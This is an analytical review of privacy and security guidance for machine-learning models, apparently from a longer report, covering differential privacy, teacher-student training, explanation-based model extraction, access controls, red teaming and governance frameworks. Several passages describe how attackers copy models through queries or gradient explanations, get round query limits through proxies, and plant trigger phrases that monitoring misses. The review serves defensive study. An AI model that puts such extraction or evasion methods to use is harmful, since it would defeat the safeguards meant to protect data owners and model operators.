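Some privacy harms can occur without an attack. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues describe a model that detects anxiety and depression in children from patterns in their voices. Once such a model exists, a recording of any child may reveal a diagnosis, even if that child had nothing to do with the original study. They conclude that protecting only the people whose data went into training is a mistake.

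This may be the paper's most important observation, but the defences that follow do little about it. They mostly protect the training data and the model, while the danger to these children comes from a model that works as intended. Restricting who may use the model would help. The other remedies are deciding whether to build it at all and setting legal limits on what people may do with it.

### Noise and differential privacy

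"Warning Signs" offers no simple solution, but it proposes eight defences for organisations to layer. The first is noise injection, which the report describes as slightly altering the training data so that a model never learns from the raw records. It names differential privacy as one of the most promising methods.

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one record can change the result of a computation. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let d and d′ be two datasets that differ by a single record. M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

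Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the record can affect the result. The second number, δ (delta), allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, and is zero in the strictest version.

Suppose ε is 1, δ is 0, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the lender used a certain person's record. The finished model can be at most e, or about 2.72, times as probable with the record as without it. However skilled the attacker is, their odds that the record was used can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of about 73%.

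The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5, the same attacker could reach 99.3%. Vassilev and colleagues report that organisations often choose large values to preserve accuracy, and that the 2020 US census release used 19.61, which puts the upper limit above 99.9999%. Real leakage may be much lower than these limits, but the guarantee does not ensure that. The guarantee also applies to a single record, so it is correspondingly weaker for a customer with ten loans in the data.

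"Warning Signs" is misleading about where differential privacy adds noise. Engineers can add it to the training data, during training, or to the results of a computation. "Warning Signs" also suggests that noise makes a model harder to manipulate. Vassilev and colleagues partly agree: differential privacy can reduce some poisoning, but it does not stop the attack and usually makes the model less accurate. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model. It also can't help the children outside the voice study, because a pattern that holds across many children remains when any one child's data is removed.

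### Intermediaries

The second defence, **intermediaries**, puts something between the raw data and the deployed model. In federated learning, several organisations or devices each train on their own data and share only updates to a common model. Nobody has to collect the records in one place, but any participant can send a malicious update. Vassilev and colleagues note that motivated attackers can get around the methods for filtering out such updates.

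The other example is the "student-teacher" approach, but Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues reverse the names. They write that several "student" models learn from parts of the data and then train the "parent" model that an organisation deploys. In the method they cite, from Papernot, Abadi and colleagues' *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), the models that learn from private data are the teachers, and they stay hidden. The teachers vote on how to label a set of public examples. A single student learns from those labels, and the organisation deploys only the student.

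"Warning Signs" also wrongly explains why this works. An endnote says that using many models makes inference harder by expanding the "attack surface", but a larger attack surface normally means more places to attack. The protection comes from training the models on separate data and adding noise to their votes. Suppose 101 hospitals each train a teacher model, and the teachers vote 51 to 50 that a scan shows a tumour. One patient's record could have changed one teacher's vote, and with it the label. Papernot and colleagues therefore add random noise to the vote counts, which hides the influence of any single teacher, and limit how many labels the student model may request.

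The result satisfies differential privacy even if an attacker can inspect the student's inner workings. On images of handwritten digits, the student was 98% accurate with an ε of 2.04. On photographs of house numbers, it was 90.66% accurate, but with an ε of 8.19, a much weaker privacy guarantee. The approach also needs public examples that resemble the private ones, which a lender may not have.

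### Transparent models and the risk of explaining them

The third defence is **transparent models**, which people can read. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues argue that a motivated attacker may learn more about a black box than its creators know. A lender that can read its model has a better chance of noticing a weakness before an attacker does.

"Warning Signs" concedes in an endnote, though, that explanations can help an attacker copy a model. It cites *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, in which Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. In a linear model the gradients are the model's weights, so a single explanation reveals the whole model. More complex models take longer to copy, but gradients still give the attacker a large advantage. According to Oksuz, Halimi and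 Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, Milli and colleagues' copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found no type of explanation that was always unsafe and no defence that always worked. Switching explanations off may not help, because an attacker can sometimes construct them from the model's predictions. An explanation can also expose the person it concerns if someone else obtains it.

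The conflict is less severe than it sounds, because a model can be readable to its developers without being public. The European court's ruling on credit scores may also require a lender to tell a refused applicant, for example, that existing debts counted most heavily. The lender can do this without letting anyone submit made-up applications and see exactly how much each input affects the result.

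### Access controls

Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues rank **access controls**, the fourth defence, among the simplest and most effective. Immuta sold access controls for data. "Warning Signs" recommends limiting who can see a model's output and watching for abuse. A company can also round the model's confidence scores to "low", "medium" and "high", which gives an attacker less information.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tested a stricter version, in which the service returns no confidence scores. Their attacks still produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra queries are a real obstacle if they are expensive or the company notices them, but they were a small one in 2016, when 100,000 queries would have cost $50 at Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000.

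The distillation dispute tested access controls on a larger scale. After DeepSeek's distillation came to light, American companies tightened their controls, but Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad, according to a House committee report covered by ASIS, an association of security professionals. Vassilev and colleagues say well-resourced attackers can also circumvent query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Access controls are probably still the most worthwhile of the eight for an ordinary lender, whose attackers are less determined than a national AI industry. They don't protect against poisoned web pages, and they stop working once a company publishes the model itself.

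### Monitoring, documentation, testing and tools

The last four defences help an organisation notice and repair damage more than prevent it. **Monitoring** may reveal a customer who sends thousands of strange queries, but it is much less likely to reveal a planted trigger phrase, because the model behaves normally until somebody uses it. **Documentation** of where training data came from lets a team trace a bad source and retrain without it, but does not stop any attack.

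**Red teaming**, in which friendly testers attack the organisation's own model, has become more valuable since 2019. Vassilev and colleagues recommend it alongside differential privacy, which sets an upper limit on how much data can leak. Testers plant artificial, easily recognised records in the training data and check whether the model reveals them. A successful attack proves that the model leaks at least some data, but if the testers find nothing, a better attacker might still succeed.

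The eighth defence is **open source tools**, which "Warning Signs" acknowledges were still in development. One tool it lists, TensorFlow Privacy, now includes ready-made membership inference attacks, so the lender's validators could try one on their own model without writing it.

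## How were the reports received, and what followed from them?

Both papers got some publicity and a place in professional libraries. There is little published discussion of their arguments, and even less public evidence that anyone adopted their advice. But companies rarely publish their internal procedures, so some may have followed either paper closely without outsiders knowing.

### Publicity and professional libraries

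FPF's page for Burt and colleagues' paper lists eight press items. Five are copies of the press release, on services such as Business Wire and Datanami. The other three are articles: "Does your company use machine learning? Here's how to think about the risks" in Fast Company, "Moving fast without breaking data" on ZDNet, and a Thomson Reuters piece for subscribers.

O'Reilly gave Burt and his colleagues more attention than anyone else did. The host of an O'Reilly podcast with Burt and Touw wrote in its introduction that the paper went "far beyond" the host's own earlier list of things to consider before deploying a model. In March 2019, Burt, Touw and colleagues (2019) offered executives a three-and-a-half-hour tutorial, *Successfully deploy machine learning while managing its risks*, at O'Reilly's Strata conference in San Francisco. Two people rated the tutorial, and both gave it the highest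 score.

The New York conference included two panels on 25 September 2019, five days after "Warning Signs" came out. The first, on failures in practice, had speakers from Google Brain, Mastercard and IDEMIA, a maker of biometric systems. The second, O'Reilly's *Regulations and the future of data*, covered ways to regulate AI. Burt and Leong convened both, so the panels count more as promotion than as independent assessment.

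The three library listings are brief, and none evaluates the reports' advice. The IAPP lists "Warning Signs" in its resource centre and has approved it for three continuing-education credits, which gives certified privacy professionals a practical reason to read it. FinRegLab, a US research group on financial technology, describes "Beyond Explainability" in two sentences and misdates it to 2019 instead of 2018. Altiorem, an online finance library, has a longer summary of the recommendations in "Beyond Explainability". The summary mentions $8 trillion in expected US investment but omits that the figure, from the consultancy Bain & Company, is for automation in general.

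### The Montreal summary

Connor Wright's November 2020 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute of Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues' work is probably the fullest public discussion of either paper. Wright compares machine learning with medicine, which has a long history of cases and shared standards such as the Hippocratic oath. Machine learning has nothing similar, Wright argues, so developers must each decide what counts as secure, and their customers cannot easily judge the result. Wright's "most important take-away" is the call for mixed teams, in which lawyers and technical staff fill gaps in each other's knowledge.

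Wright, however, misreads the harm to people outside the training data. "Warning Signs" describes the harm that arises when a pattern found in the sample also holds for them. Wright's summary treats this as a fallacy of generalisation, in which somebody applies the pattern to a wider public for whom it may not hold. Wright's version would apply if the model that detects depression in children's voices failed on children with an unfamiliar accent, and the developers could reduce that problem by recording more children and testing again. But if the model works on everyone, improving it further only makes the privacy problem worse.

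The summary also describes the defences uncritically. Wright accepts that noise prevents attackers from reconstructing a model, although differential privacy does not guarantee this. Wright also thinks that opening the black box would leave "no possibility" of an attacker knowing more than the designers, but people who can read a model may still overlook a weakness in it.

### Official reports, scholarship and adoption

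The clearest official use is in *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a paper from the Financial Inclusion Global Initiative (FIGI), whose partners include the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A footnote cites "Beyond Explainability" as the source of the paper's summary of risk management in machine learning.

Shortly before that note, FIGI suggests three lines of defense that divide the work as "Beyond Explainability" does. It cites only bank rules for this, but Burt and colleagues list the American and European rules in an endnote, so FIGI probably took this passage from the 2018 paper too. FIGI also goes further than the paper by asking that the lines have separate incentives as well as separate roles. Two data scientists who validate each other's models would not meet that condition.

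The evidence from NIST is weaker. The playbook for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends an inventory of models, a record of the alternatives a team considered, and risk scales that may use red, amber and green. These recommendations resemble the 2018 paper, but the references listed for them include SR 11-7 and the OCC's handbook on model risk, and neither white paper. The most likely explanation is that NIST and Burt's group used the same banking sources.

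Few scholarly works seem to cite the reports. Most surprisingly, Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) does not cite "Beyond Explainability", even though the article is about the structure that the 2018 paper recommends. Schuett writes that there seemed to be no concrete proposal for applying the three lines to organisations that develop and deploy AI. The 2018 paper does make such a proposal, although one could argue that it is too thin to count, since it leaves open who belongs in the third line.

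The Hedge Fund Law Report reported that companies facing AI regulation were turning to the three lines of defence to reassure regulators and the public, but were finding the framework's rigour hard to combine with "ethics-by-design thinking". Its experts included people from FPF and from bnh.ai, a law firm where Burt was managing partner. This is some evidence that the general idea spread and that FPF and bnh.ai helped to promote it, but it is poor evidence of the 2018 paper's influence, because companies could just as well have got the idea from their own auditors.

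### Was it the "first-ever" framework?

Burt and colleagues wrote only that no "commonly agreed upon" framework existed, which allows for several disputed ones. In their press release, the Future of Privacy Forum and Immuta claimed a "first-ever framework for practitioners". Immuta called Burt and colleagues' paper the "first-ever standard" on its download page, which is odder still, because a document becomes a standard when other organisations accept it.

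The endnotes to "Beyond Explainability" contradict the broad version of the claim. Besides SR 11-7, they cite the European Central Bank's guide to reviewing banks' internal models and AI Now's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, subtitled "a practical framework for public agency accountability". AI Now's report appeared in April 2018, two months before "Beyond Explainability".

FIGI lists other documents that were in circulation: the engineering association IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (released for consultation in 2016), the Asilomar AI Principles (2017), and a software industry association's principles (also 2017). These are weaker counterexamples because a principle that AI should be safe or fair does not help the invented lender decide who should check its loan model, or when.

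The endnotes leave out a closer predecessor. According to Schuett, the Institute of Internal Auditors proposed an AI auditing framework in a three-part series that began in 2017, and the framework referred to the three lines of defense, though they played no key role in it. FPF and Immuta could still have said that theirs was the first such procedure for data scientists and lawyers outside banking, which may be true, but they offered no evidence for it.

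### Did Immuta's business shape the advice?

Immuta sold software that controls who can use which data, and both papers recommend such controls. "Beyond Explainability" says nothing is more important than understanding a model's data, and an endnote includes permissions and access controls as part of managing that data. "Warning Signs" lists access controls among the simplest and most effective defences. The Future of Privacy Forum's press release for "Warning Signs" included Immuta's description of its product as a way to give people quick access to sensitive data while protecting it.

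FPF's involvement only partly answers the concern, since most of its money came from companies. The two organisations did not say in either press release whether Immuta had paid FPF for the joint work. Readers had to send comments on the 2018 paper to an Immuta address.

Even so, there is a good case for the advice. Bank regulators were asking for documentation and independent checks in 2011, three years before Immuta existed. Burt and colleagues quote a 2015 paper by engineers at Google, which had no stake in Immuta's sales. According to the paper, without access controls other systems start to use a model's output unnoticed, and a later change to the model then affects them in unexpected ways. Most of the 2018 procedure also takes staff time but no special software.

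If commercial interest affected the papers, it more likely affected what they left out. Both start with a company that wants to use machine learning, and offer little help in deciding whether it should. That suits a vendor and the companies that support FPF.

### "Data Protection by Process"

In December 2019, FPF and Immuta followed "Warning Signs" with *Data Protection by Process* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Rossi and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2019), which covers Article 25 of the GDPR. Article 25 requires an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data to build data protection into the processing from the start. Many people thought machine learning could not meet this requirement, because it needs a lot of data and the law allows organisations to use only as much as necessary.

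The paper proposes a ten-step workflow. The lender would write down its model's purpose, find a legal basis for using applicants' data, and work out how much data it needs. It would check that the data is accurate, assess the model's fairness and decide when to delete the data. It would then secure the data and the model, explain the processing to applicants, give them a way to exercise rights such as correction and objection, and keep auditing how staff use the data.

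At each stage of a project, the team also lists failure modes, or ways the system could go wrong, and assigns four kinds of controls to each.

| Kind of control | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Make sure staff know the risks and their duties | Supervision, written procedures |
| Detective | Notice problems | Monitoring access to data and outputs, methods for interpreting a model |
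| Preventive | Stop a failure before it happens | Access control, differential privacy |
| Corrective | Limit or repair the damage | Complaint procedures, plans for a data breach |

Immuta's interest is visible here too. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues consider preventive controls the most powerful in principle, and access control the most obvious of them. They also recommend data virtualization, which lets people work with data from many sources without copying it. This sounds much like Immuta's product. But they add that preventive controls do not cover every legal principle and that automatic controls always need human procedures as well.

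The paper argues that extra data becomes less useful to the developer, while each record remains just as sensitive for the person it describes. For example, if 5% of borrowers default, a random sample of 10,000 loans estimates that rate with a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. Another 30,000 loans would reduce the error only to 0.11 points, but would expose 30,000 more records to a possible leak. The lender should therefore stop collecting data, or delete the surplus, once more data no longer noticeably improves the model. This advice is sound for common cases but harder to apply to small groups. They may have too few members even in a large dataset, so the paper recommends sampling that keeps them well represented.

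The paper goes further than "Beyond Explainability" on fairness by giving definitions that a team can test. Statistical parity requires approval rates to be nearly equal across groups, so a lender that approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B fails. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same outcome rates whatever their group. The lender's model could pass that test if applicants with equal scores repay equally often in both groups. A team therefore has to choose a definition before it can report that a model is fair, and the paper acknowledges that there is no agreement on which one to choose.

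The paper also calls this harm to outsiders "collective harm" and defines it as harm to people affected by a model's predictions, even if the model was not trained on their data. Its examples are a better-qualified candidate overlooked by an algorithm and a loan applicant refused because of historical bias. These are bad decisions, closer to Wright's later reading than to the original worry about accurate decisions. The children in the voice example fit the definition, but none of the paper's five causes of unfairness would apply to a model that diagnosed them correctly.

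### "Ten Questions on AI Risk"

bnh.ai worked with the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) to prepare FPF's *Ten Questions on AI Risk*, a much shorter checklist. It is for companies that use AI systems without developing them, and that often have few technical staff but still take on responsibility for overseeing the systems. "Beyond Explainability" had acknowledged that it made no allowance for smaller organisations, and ten questions are easier for them to manage than the 38 in its checklist. FPF describes the ten questions as an initial guide that each company should adapt to its own products.

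### Three lines of defense for AI companies

Schuett's 2023 proposal resembles "Beyond Explainability", but nothing in the proposal suggests that it derives from the report. Schuett works mainly from the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2020 version of the three lines. Burt and colleagues credit bank guidance for their version and mention the institute's 2013 version only in an endnote.

The proposal is for companies that develop the most advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it covers the organisation of the whole company rather than the review of one model. Managers of research and products form the first line and own the risks. Risk, legal and compliance teams form the second, which supports and challenges those managers. Internal audit is the third line and reports directly to the board, so that directors do not depend on executives for all their information. The proposal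 therefore settles who belongs in the third line. It also assigns the second line to specialist teams, whereas Burt and colleagues wanted validators who build models on other projects.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the three lines model, although the figure excludes respondents who did not know the model. Schuett acknowledges finding no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but it covered only internal audit and measured perceived rather than actual risk.

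Critics argue that the second line is often too close to the people who make the profits, lacks the expertise to challenge them, and gets only the information they choose to share. Others fear a false sense of security, because each line can assume that another has caught the problem. Schuett thinks the structure can still help by exposing gaps in coverage, but admits that this argument is theoretical. The 2018 paper's recommendation of three lines is similarly uncertain, because the paper cites no evidence that they work.
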